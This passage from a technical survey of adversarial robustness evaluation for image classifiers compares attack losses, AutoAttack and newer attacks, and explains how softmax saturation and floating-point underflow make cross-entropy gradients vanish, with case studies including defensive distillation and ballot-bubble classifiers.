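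Four of the 43 models account for about four fifths of the average gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss under APGD. On the most extreme of them, a CIFAR-10 network, measured robust accuracy was 85.6% with cross-entropy and less than 0.2% with the margin loss. On the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the better choice by about one point. The choice of loss therefore makes little difference for a well-behaved model, but an evaluator who doesn't know whether a model is well behaved needs to try more than one loss.

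DLR was the more reliable of the two margin-based losses. When each loss was used with its best attack, the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did on a single model, and never more than 5 points lower. On models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

Most of the models on which APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD were ones where the largest fixed step, 2ε, worked best. One CIFAR-10 model, trained with feature scattering, kept 67.4% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD with steps of ε/10, but only 57.3% with steps of 2ε. Under APGD it kept 62.0%. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of such models are misleading, and compare PGD with very large steps to an "informed random search". APGD loses the accidental benefit of large steps when it shortens them.

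Xie and colleagues got similar results on newer models. They tested 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness. With cross-entropy, replacing ordinary PGD with APGD changed robust accuracy by at most about 0.4 points. Keeping ordinary PGD but replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin lowered it by 1.2 to 8.4 points.

### Target classes and start points

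An untargeted margin loss pushes towards the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. That class may have no adversarial example within the bound, even when another class does. The MultiTargeted attack by Gowal and colleagues avoids this problem by running PGD once for each wrong class t, each time maximising z_t − z_y. This takes nine runs with ten classes and would take 999 with ImageNet's 1,000.

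Croce and Hein limit the computation by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They compared this targeted version of APGD with DLR to an untargeted version with five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was lower under the targeted version for 35 of 36 models. The difference was 1.75 points on the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, and 12.5 points on another model. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain some of the improvement. But it can't explain all of it, because the targeted version was weaker on six of nine MNIST models despite its extra runs.

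Random starts are also meant to add variety, but different starts within the same bound often give nearly the same logits because the effects of random pixel changes largely cancel. Tashiro and colleagues addressed this with output-diversified initialisation. Before the attack begins, the method draws a random direction in the space of logits and takes a few gradient steps on the input to move the logits that way. Different starts then move the classifier's output towards different mixtures of classes, though each run needs a few additional gradient steps.

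An attack can also use a different loss to choose its starting point. The probability margin attack (PMA) by Xie and colleagues first either raises p_max or lowers p_y alone, then maximises the full difference between them, starting from the resulting point. This two-stage design comes from an earlier attack, margin decomposition. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to zero along a cosine curve. Like APGD, PMA therefore explores first and refines later, but its schedule is fixed.

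### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD and APGD search for the highest loss within a given bound. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such fixed-budget attacks from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image. The share of images whose distance is at most ε is the success rate for that bound, so a single run estimates robust accuracy at every ε. A fixed-budget attack normally needs a new run for each bound.

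Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a minimum-norm attack that Croce and Hein published separately, uses both the logit margin and its gradient. If the margin were linear, as in the earlier example with three input values, dividing it by the dual norm of its gradient would give the exact distance to the decision boundary. Real decision boundaries curve, so FAB moves to the estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats, while keeping the point close to the original image.

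The original version of FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which takes too much computation when there are many classes. A targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one chosen wrong class. FAB does not use softmax, and Croce and Hein report that it appears to work even on some models with gradient masking. It is poorly suited to models with random outputs because it returns points very near the boundary, where a slight change in the model can make the classification correct again.

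The fast minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues (2021) is closer to PGD. It takes gradient steps within a bound, which it shrinks when the current point fools the classifier and enlarges otherwise. The bound therefore settles around the smallest distance at which this search succeeds.

### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines several of these variants into a fixed test with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein give the following composition for deterministic models:

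| Attack | What it optimises | Runs per image | Budget per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 steps |
| APGD | Targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted version | Smallest perturbation | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Margin-based score, no gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Running every attack in full takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where the gradient is useless.

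Combining the attacks matters because each one fails badly on some model. Targeted APGD with DLR was the most reliable on the published defences that Croce and Hein tested, but in its worst case it left robust accuracy almost 12 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gap for APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points. Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy in the set partly because it gave the best results on randomised models, where lowering the classifier's confidence helps an adversarial example keep working despite the randomness.

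AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four attacks that Croce and Hein chose in 2020.

Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and runs 40 steps instead of 100, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. The paper argues that this does not affect its comparisons because all models face the same attack. That holds only if the shortened attack overestimates accuracy by a similar amount for every model, which it may not.

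Leaving out FAB is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained models. The 18 CIFAR models that Xie and colleagues tested kept 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points more robust accuracy under FAB alone than under the full AutoAttack. Leaving it out is riskier with an unfamiliar defence, because AutoAttack includes FAB and Square Attack mainly to catch cases where APGD fails.

### How much do newer attacks improve on AutoAttack?

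Recent attacks save a lot of computing time but find few additional adversarial examples on leading models. Xie and colleagues report that PMA alone takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Across ten leading CIFAR-10 models, PMA reduced robust accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack on two, matched it on one and reduced it less on seven, by at most 0.37 percentage points.

The recommended combination, PMA with targeted APGD, lowered robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points further than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in a reported 25% of the running time. Running PMA together with 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models lowered robust accuracy only 0.07 to 0.18 points further than AutoAttack on nine of them, and 0.99 points further on the tenth, which mixes the outputs of several classifiers. AutoAttack's estimates for leading models are therefore usually close to the lowest that any known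 combination of attacks achieves, but the gap can be larger for a model with an unusual design.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), the attack by Liu and colleagues, divides its steps into stages with different losses. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. Each later stage starts from the previous result and raises the probability margin while lowering the second, third, fourth or fifth largest probability. A 100-step run has two cycles of five stages with ten steps each.

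On eight ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised AutoAttack's average success rate by 0.41 points. On a large ImageNet model, SDM succeeded on 70.31% of images and AutoAttack on 70.52%. SDM took about 3 hours on one graphics card, while AutoAttack took 112.

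SDM's reported advantage over APGD alone is larger, averaging 4.2 to 4.5 points for ResNet-34 networks under an L-infinity bound. Much of that gain may come from the loss function, because Carlini and Wagner's margin-based attack also beat APGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 networks in this test. SDM beat the Carlini and Wagner attack by only 0.7 to 2.5 points on the four networks. But at an L-infinity bound of 16 brightness levels or more, APGD had a higher success rate than SDM on the CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues used to compare bounds.

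SDM also brings back the tuning that APGD had removed. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and acknowledge that a new architecture or dataset may need different values. Like PMA, SDM uses losses built from softmax probabilities, so its gradient can vanish on an overconfident model. Cutting computing time by 80% is useful for comparing many similar models, but does not justify these drawbacks in a single test of an unfamiliar defence.

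Differences between software libraries can outweigh all these improvements. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a test of 102 attack implementations in which APGD was one of the four most consistently effective methods. They score each implementation from 0% to 100% by how close it comes to the best results of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so an evaluator needs to report these details and the library as well as the attack's name.

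## Why can the gradient vanish on a model that is not robust?

Changing the loss can turn a failed attack into a successful one because cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax. When a classifier is very confident of the right answer, its softmax is saturated, which means the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that changing the input barely moves them. The input gradient is then tiny, and the computer may round it to zero. This can happen on a model that a small perturbation would fool, because high confidence does not mean that the decision boundary is far away.

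### The gradient of cross-entropy

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

As before, ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the input. The derivative of the logarithm is the sum of all the logits' gradients, each weighted by its class's probability. Collecting the terms in z_y gives the formula that Croce and Hein use:

∇loss = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + sum over wrong classes i of p_i∇z_i

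The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the first term splits into one part for each of them:

∇loss = sum over wrong classes i of p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y)

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum with one term for each wrong class i. Each term is the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the true class's logit, multiplied by the class's predicted probability p_i. These probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class, so every term shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. In any norm, the whole gradient is at most 1 − p_y times the largest of the logit-difference gradients.

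With two classes there is only one bracket. Let m be the logit margin and p_o the probability of the other class. Then

∇loss = −p_o∇m, where p_o = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

Once the margin m is more than a few units, p_o is close to exp(−m), and each further unit of margin divides the gradient by about 2.7. Its direction does not change, so in exact arithmetic the sign step would stay the same.

### Rounding and underflow

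Computers use approximate arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. The next number above 1 is 1 + 2^−23, about 1.00000012. The smallest positive number with full precision, called the smallest normal number, is 2^−126, about 1.2 × 10^−38. Below it are subnormal numbers, which lose significant digits as they get smaller, down to 2^−149, about 1.4 × 10^−45. Some hardware and software settings replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time.

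To get the input gradient, the software first computes how the loss changes with each logit. For two classes, this gives a weight of p_y − 1 for ∇z_y and a weight of p_o for ∇z_o. The two weights should be equal and opposite. The usual calculation divides by 1 + exp(−m) to get the probabilities and then subtracts 1 from p_y, which leads to three ranges of the margin:

- **Below about 17**, both weights survive, though the true class's weight loses accuracy before it disappears. At a margin of 15 it should be −3.06 × 10^−7, but 32-bit arithmetic gives −3.58 × 10^−7, which is 17% too large.
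- **Between about 17 and 87**, exp(−m) is less than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so 1 + exp(−m) rounds to 1 and the true class's weight becomes exactly zero. The other class's weight is still accurate. The computed gradient is p_o∇z_o instead of p_o(∇z_o − ∇z_y).
- **Above about 87**, p_o is below the smallest normal number. If the system replaces subnormal numbers with zero, the whole gradient is exactly zero. Otherwise p_o survives with reduced accuracy up to a margin of about 103.

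In the middle range the gradient is nonzero but lacks the true-class term, so an attack that follows it raises the wrong class's logit without regard to the true class's. Suppose an image has two pixel values, with ∇z_o = (1, 1) and ∇z_y = (3, −1). The correct direction is ∇z_o − ∇z_y = (−2, 2), so a sign step of size α lowers the first value, raises the second and reduces the margin by 4α. Without the true-class term the direction is (1, 1), and the step raises both logits by 2α, which leaves the margin unchanged.

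How much losing one term weakens the attack depends on the network. If the two logits have opposite gradients (∇z_y = −∇z_o), losing one term only halves the gradient, and the sign step stays the same.

The limits follow by arithmetic from the number formats, and nobody has to measure them. For the three standard formats, the margins are:

| Format | True class's weight rounds to zero | Other class's probability reaches the smallest normal number | Other class's probability reaches the smallest subnormal number |
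|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

The last column agrees with the underflow limits in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Croce and Hein give the range of single precision as base-2 exponents from roughly −127 to 127, and 2^−127 corresponds to a margin of 88. The figure 16.6 appears twice because half the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number happens to equal the smallest 16-bit subnormal number.

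In practice a gradient can reach zero somewhat earlier. Software that averages the loss over a batch divides each image's gradient by the batch size, which lowers the underflow limits by about 7 for a batch of 1,000 images. The gradient then passes back through the network's layers, where small derivatives can shrink it further.

### The same decisions with a different gradient

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes no decision, so it cannot change how robust a model is. It does change the cross-entropy gradient. The earlier example with three input values had a margin of 0.7, with gradient (2, −1, 0.5), and an L-infinity attack succeeded once ε exceeded 0.2. The table shows what happens to the cross-entropy gradient at the original input when the logits grow:

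| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Other class's probability | Exact L1 norm of the gradient | Terms left in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 1.16 | Both |
| 10 | 7 | 0.0009 | 0.032 | Both |
| 30 | 21 | 7.6 × 10^−10 | 8.0 × 10^−8 | Other class's only |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 × 10^−31 | 1.4 × 10^−28 | Other class's only |
| 130 | 91 | 3.0 × 10^−40 | 1.4 × 10^−37 | Other class's or none |
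| 150 | 105 | 2.5 × 10^−46 | 1.3 × 10^−43 | None |

A perturbation just above 0.2 fools all six versions. On the last one, PGD with cross-entropy would not move from the original input.

Ordinary training can produce large logits. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, scaling up its logits lowers the cross-entropy further, so the loss alone does not limit their growth. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) points to large weights as the direct cause. If a layer's weights all double, so do the differences between its outputs. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduces the effect.

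### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the best-known defence whose apparent success came from saturation. It trains one network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature well above 1. A second network then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

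Training at temperature T divides the logits by T, so they must be T times as large to produce a given probability. Suppose T is 20 and a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 in training. The two logits then differ by 4.6 after the division and by 92 before it. When the temperature returns to 1, the other class's probability falls to about 10^−40, below the smallest normal 32-bit number. An attack that uses cross-entropy then gets little or no usable gradient, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

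Lee and Chandrakasan recount that black-box attacks broke the defence, although it had seemed to resist white-box ones. Carlini and Wagner found that the white-box attacks failed because of the large logit margins. Their attack succeeded because its margin loss avoids the softmax. Dividing the logits by T again before computing the loss would also undo the softmax's saturation.

### Dividing the logits restores the attack

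Croce and Hein tested this kind of division on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published as robust in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, at an L-infinity bound of 0.031. For each version they recorded the robust accuracy on 1,000 test images and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

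With the original logits, almost every entry of the input gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack much more effective. All four versions of the model make the same decisions, so only the quality of the gradient can explain the difference.

Their comparison of attacks on the full test set shows how large the error was. The network classified 81.30% of the unaltered images correctly. With cross-entropy, plain PGD and PGD with momentum lowered accuracy only to 78.94% at all three step sizes, and APGD gave the same result. An attack that cannot move the input would give this pattern, because neither step size nor momentum matters when the gradient is zero. With the margin loss, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 lowered accuracy to 40.21%. Square Attack, which uses random changes instead of gradients, lowered it to 47.99%, so it exposed far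 more errors than following the cross-entropy gradient.

### Losses that set their own scale

A fixed divisor such as 100 suits some models and not others, so Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu proposed a loss in 2023 that chooses the scale for each input. They called it MIFPE, for minimising the impact of floating-point errors. Let Δ be the difference between the two largest logits. Then

MIFPE loss = cross-entropy of (T · z / Δ), with T = 1

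The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Dividing the logits by Δ makes the two largest differ by exactly 1, however large they were before. In a two-class model, the less likely class then has a probability of 0.27, which is far from any rounding or underflow limit.

The value T = 1 came from experiment. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors*, which Yu and Xu wrote with three colleagues in 2025, derives a replacement called t* and names the resulting loss T-MIFPE. The derivation looks at the weight that the rescaled loss puts on the gradient between the two largest logits while the image is still correctly classified:

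weight = (t / Δ) · (1 − p_top)

Here p_top is the largest probability after rescaling by t/Δ. A larger t increases the first factor but saturates the softmax and so reduces the second. The paper assumes a rounding error of fixed maximum size, 2^−23 for 32-bit numbers, so the relative error is smallest where the weight is largest. The value t* maximises the weight, and the attack recomputes t* from the current logits before every step.

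For two classes, the condition for the maximum reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives t* ≈ 1.28. The weight at that point is about 4% larger than at MIFPE's t = 1. With ten classes, t* is largest, about 2.1, when all nine wrong classes have the same logit. The theory therefore predicts little difference between the two losses on a correctly classified image.

Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, the corresponding weight keeps growing with t, and the only limit is underflow. The paper then uses

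t* = max(1, λΔ / (largest logit − z_y))

where λ is 103.28 for 32-bit numbers. This part of the rule cannot affect robust accuracy if the evaluator has already counted the image as misclassified.

The paper tested both losses with 100 steps of PGD, using momentum and a step size that fell from 2ε to zero. The robust accuracies below are for four of its CIFAR-10 models, at an L-infinity bound of about 8 brightness levels. The level-set model is by Atzmon and colleagues, and TRADES and MMA are variants of adversarial training.

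| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set model | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 91.10% clean accuracy | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

On the level-set model, robust accuracy was 39 points lower under T-MIFPE than under cross-entropy. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models under this bound, it was 0.6 to 3.2 points lower. T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all of them except the MMA model, where it left robust accuracy more than 7 points higher than AutoAttack did. Its advantage over MIFPE was at most 0.19 points on these 15 models, and it did slightly worse on two ImageNet models.

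The paper cites the consistent improvement over cross-entropy as evidence that floating-point error is a core weakness of that loss. The results on the level-set model support this, but the plain margin loss repaired the attack on that model just as well. The smaller gains on ordinary adversarially trained models have another possible explanation. With more than two classes, rescaling the logits changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic, because it changes the relative weights of the wrong classes. If the logits of two wrong classes differ by 2, the class with the larger logit gets 7.4 times the weight of the other. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces that ratio to 1.2.

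Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations, because it would reduce the rounding error without changing the relative weights. Testing a two-class model would also help, because rescaling cannot change the exact direction of its gradient.

### Ballot classifiers without a defence

Saturation can make an attack fail completely even on an undefended network. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that label a 40 by 50 pixel image of a ballot bubble as marked or unmarked. They trained common types of model rather than copying any vendor's system, and they used no adversarial training or other defence.

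They trained each model on two greyscale datasets. The plain dataset has 42,679 images of blank or filled bubbles. The combined dataset adds 423,703 artificial images called swatches, which lie close to the border between a mark and a non-mark. The plain task is easy, and all three models in the gradient test below classified at least 99.9% of the plain validation images correctly after training on the plain dataset. These models are a linear support vector machine (SVM), a small convolutional network called SimpleCNN and a larger one called ResNet-20.

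Mahmood and colleagues attacked these three models with 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with ε = 0.031 and steps of 0.00155. At each step they checked whether the largest absolute entry of the input gradient was exactly 0. They did this for 500 marks and 500 non-marks from the plain validation images, all of them correctly classified at the start. The number of images with a zero gradient at the first step was:

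| Model | Training data | Marks (of 500) | Non-marks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Plain | 0 | 0 |
| SVM | Combined | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Plain | 500 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Combined | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Plain | 500 | 500 |
| ResNet-20 | Combined | 23 | 156 |

PGD fails if it starts from the original image and the gradient there is zero, because it never moves and computes the same zero gradient at each of its 20 steps. Mahmood and colleagues note that a random start does not reliably solve this, because zero gradients are so common that the attack can encounter them again at later steps.

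Zero gradients also occurred on swatches, though less often for most models. ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles had a zero gradient on 496 of 500 swatch marks and all 500 swatch non-marks, while SimpleCNN with the same training had a zero gradient on only 28 of the marks and none of the non-marks.

#### Two swatches and their logits

To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking swatches, both of them marks. The gradient was zero for the swatch with logits of 49.218 and −48.582, but not for the one with logits of 18.516 and −18.059.

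The first swatch has a margin of 97.8. The exponentials of its logits are 2.4 × 10^21 and 8.0 × 10^−22, so the non-mark probability is about 3.4 × 10^−43. Mahmood and colleagues report that this division underflows to zero, which leaves probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 and a gradient of zero. The value is below the smallest normal 32-bit number, as they say, but it is about 240 times the smallest subnormal number, so the division gives zero only if the system replaces subnormal numbers with zero. If the system keeps them, the gradient could still become zero in an earlier layer.

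The second swatch has a margin of 36.6, in the middle range. In 32-bit arithmetic, its non-mark probability of 1.3 × 10^−16 stays above zero, but the true class's weight should already round to zero. A check for exact zeros would miss this error. The error may do little harm here, because the two logits are nearly mirror images and their gradients may be too.

Mahmood and colleagues also blame TensorFloat-32, a shortened number format that NVIDIA chips use to speed up convolutions. It has only 10 bits for the digits, which makes the logits less accurate, but it has the same 8 exponent bits as the ordinary 32-bit format, so underflow does not start at a smaller margin. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that the problem also occurs with ordinary 32-bit numbers. They did not test 64-bit numbers, which could represent the first swatch's non-mark probability but would still round away the true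 class's weight.

#### Robust accuracy under two losses

Mahmood and colleagues then ran APGD with cross-entropy and with a two-class version of the DLR loss. DLR needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which is the plain margin loss.

They again used 500 marks and 500 non-marks from the plain images and raised the L-infinity bound from 4/255 to 255/255. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other image, including a correctly classified one of the opposite class. The true robust accuracy is therefore 0 for all of these models, and any higher measured accuracy means the attack failed on some images.

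| Model and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, plain | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-20, plain | Two-class DLR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.921 | 0.500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, combined | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.304 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| ResNet-20, combined | Two-class DLR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
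| SimpleCNN, plain | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| SimpleCNN, plain | Two-class DLR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.584 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN, combined | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| SimpleCNN, combined | Two-class DLR | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, combined | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.453 |
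| VGG-16, combined | Two-class DLR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-gradient counts closely match several of these failures. ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles had a zero gradient on all 1,000 images, and the cross-entropy attack never fooled it. SimpleCNN had a zero gradient on 500 or 498 of 1,000 images, and its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack never fell below 0.498. The SVM had no zero gradients, and its results were identical under both losses at every bound. This evidence is imperfect because the counts come from PGD and the accuracies from APGD, with separate random samples of images.

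ResNet-20 trained on the combined data shows the limits of counting zero gradients only at the start of the attack. Its 179 zero gradients are consistent with its accuracy of 0.168 at the smallest bound, but they don't explain the rise to 0.647 at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the bound ε, because a larger bound allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. One likely reason for the measured rise is that APGD's first step is 2ε, so a larger bound moves the attack further from the original image in that step, possibly to a point where the softmax is saturated.

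The same effect may explain why VGG-16, a much larger convolutional network, went from 0 at a bound of 64/255 to 0.453 at 255/255. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the rise to difficulty in estimating the gradient, but they did not publish zero-gradient counts for this model. The choice of loss must also contribute, because APGD with the two-class DLR loss reached 0 at both bounds.

These results show less clearly what happens in the middle range of the margin. For SimpleCNN trained on plain bubbles, the average mark probability on non-marks was 1.4 × 10^−21, a margin of about 48. Those images had nonzero gradients but should have lost the true-class term. With an unlimited bound, cross-entropy still fooled the model on half of all images, presumably the non-marks. At 64/255 it fooled the model on none, while the two-class DLR loss succeeded on 41.6%. Either distorted gradients on non-marks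 or zero gradients on marks could explain this gap. The published accuracies do not separate the two classes, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

A vanished gradient does not prove that a model is weak either. ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles kept an accuracy of 1.000 under both losses at 8/255, the largest change that Mahmood and colleagues regard as unnoticeable in a digital image. The cross-entropy attack matched the result of the better attack only because it had no gradient to follow. ResNet-20 trained on the combined data had far fewer zero gradients, yet the attack using the two-class DLR loss fooled it on every image at 4/255.

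### Earlier evidence from undefended networks

Mahmood and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to observe this in classifiers without a defence. Lee and Chandrakasan had reported a closely related problem five years earlier in networks trained conventionally on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet. Many of the images on which attacks failed had a cross-entropy below 10^−8. For two classes, that is a margin above 18.4, where 32-bit arithmetic has already removed the true-class term.

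To get around this, they switched to a targeted attack that tries to raise the probability p_t of the second most likely class t. The gradient it follows is

∇log p_t = sum over all other classes i of p_i(∇z_t − ∇z_i)

When p_y is close to 1, this is almost exactly ∇z_t − ∇z_y, with no small factor shrinking it. The targeted loss therefore has a large gradient on the images where the ordinary loss has almost none. In their tests, using the targeted loss generally worked better than dividing the logits by a constant.

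They applied the targeted version to the images on which the ordinary attack had failed. At an L-infinity bound of 4/255, accuracy changed as follows for five of their eight networks, all trained without explicit regularisation:

| Dataset and network | FGSM | FGSM with correction | PGD | PGD with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 19.50% | 10.79% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
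| SVHN, WideResNet | 49.74% | 45.46% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.10% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

The PGD comparison is fairer than the FGSM comparison because Lee and Chandrakasan gave ordinary PGD extra random starts to match the total number of attempts. FGSM has no random start, so some of its improvement may come just from having a second try.

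The ballot study's claim to be first holds only in a narrow sense. Lee and Chandrakasan had already shown that saturation interferes with attacks on undefended networks, but ordinary PGD still reduced the accuracy of all their networks to below 8%. The ballot study adds a more extreme case, in which the gradient is exactly zero on every test image and the attack fails even with no effective limit on the perturbation.

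Even the milder form can distort comparisons between models. Lee and Chandrakasan trained small CIFAR-10 networks of different widths and attacked them with PGD at an L2 bound of 1. The widest network had 16 times as many outputs per layer as the narrowest and appeared 10.14 points more robust. After they corrected for saturation and for the non-smooth parts of the network, the advantage fell to 0.41 points. In another test, removing most of the weights from a network trained without weight decay seemed to lower robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the drop was only about one point after correction. They attribute most of the discrepancy to saturation in the original network, which made it look more robust than it was.

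Black-box tests that build adversarial examples on a substitute network can have the same problem, because the substitute can be saturated too. When Lee and Chandrakasan used a substitute trained without explicit regularisation, the same two corrections changed the target networks' measured accuracy by an average of 11.16 points at an L2 bound of 0.5.

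## When does a small gradient mean that a model is hard to attack?

Saturation shrinks the cross-entropy gradient but does not move the decision boundary. The gradient of the logit margin is more informative because it gives the rate at which an attacker can push the margin towards zero. If that rate stays low all the way to the boundary, the attacker needs a large perturbation.

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

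Write m for the logit margin and ‖∇m‖ for the dual norm of its gradient. As in the earlier linear example with three input values, the decision should flip at

distance ≈ m / ‖∇m‖

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-largest logit. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and two others have logits of 3 and 1, and the gradients of their differences from the true logit have norms of 10 and 40. Dividing each difference by its gradient norm gives estimated distances of 2/10 = 0.2 and 4/40 = 0.1, so the class with a logit of 1 is the easier target. Estimating the distance to the nearest boundary therefore requires computing this ratio for every wrong class and taking the smallest.

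*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows that this ratio is exact for linear classifiers if pixels can take any value. On a deep network, the gradient changes between the image and the boundary, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

The earlier example with two pixel values shows both errors. The model misclassifies the image when the loss a + b − 5ab exceeds 0.5, so we can use 0.5 minus the loss as the margin. At the original image, the margin is 0.5 and its gradient has an L1 norm of 2, so the estimated distance is 0.25, which is less than the true L-infinity distance of 0.316. At the saddle (0.2, 0.2), the margin is 0.3 and the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite, but the boundary is only 0.245 away.

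### How curvature limits the estimate

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, work out what else has to be small. Let ω(r) be the largest error of the linear approximation, in the attacker's favour, for perturbations of size up to r. No adversarial example exists within distance r if

m − ω(r) ≥ r‖∇m‖

A model is therefore robust at an input if the margin is large, the gradient is small and the linear approximation is accurate. A small gradient alone is not enough, because the model can be flat at the input and steep a short distance away. This is a particular risk with networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient of such a network is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the borders between pieces.

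For smooth networks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, turn this condition into a formula. If b is the dual norm of the margin's gradient at the input and *a* is the largest curvature nearby, the decision cannot change within

r = (−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a

In the two-pixel example, *a* is 10. The formula gives 0.174 at the original image, below the true value of 0.316, and 0.245 at the saddle, which is the true value there. When *b* is zero, the formula reduces to √(2*m*/*a*), so shrinking an already small gradient barely increases the result unless the curvature also falls.

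### A guarantee from the largest nearby gradient

Hein and Andriushchenko avoid the need to measure curvature by using the largest gradient anywhere near the input. For each wrong class j, let L_j(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of z_y − z_j within distance R of the image. A perturbation of size r inside that region can lower the difference by at most r · L_j(R). The decision therefore cannot change within

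min(R, smallest value over j of (z_y − z_j) / L_j(R))

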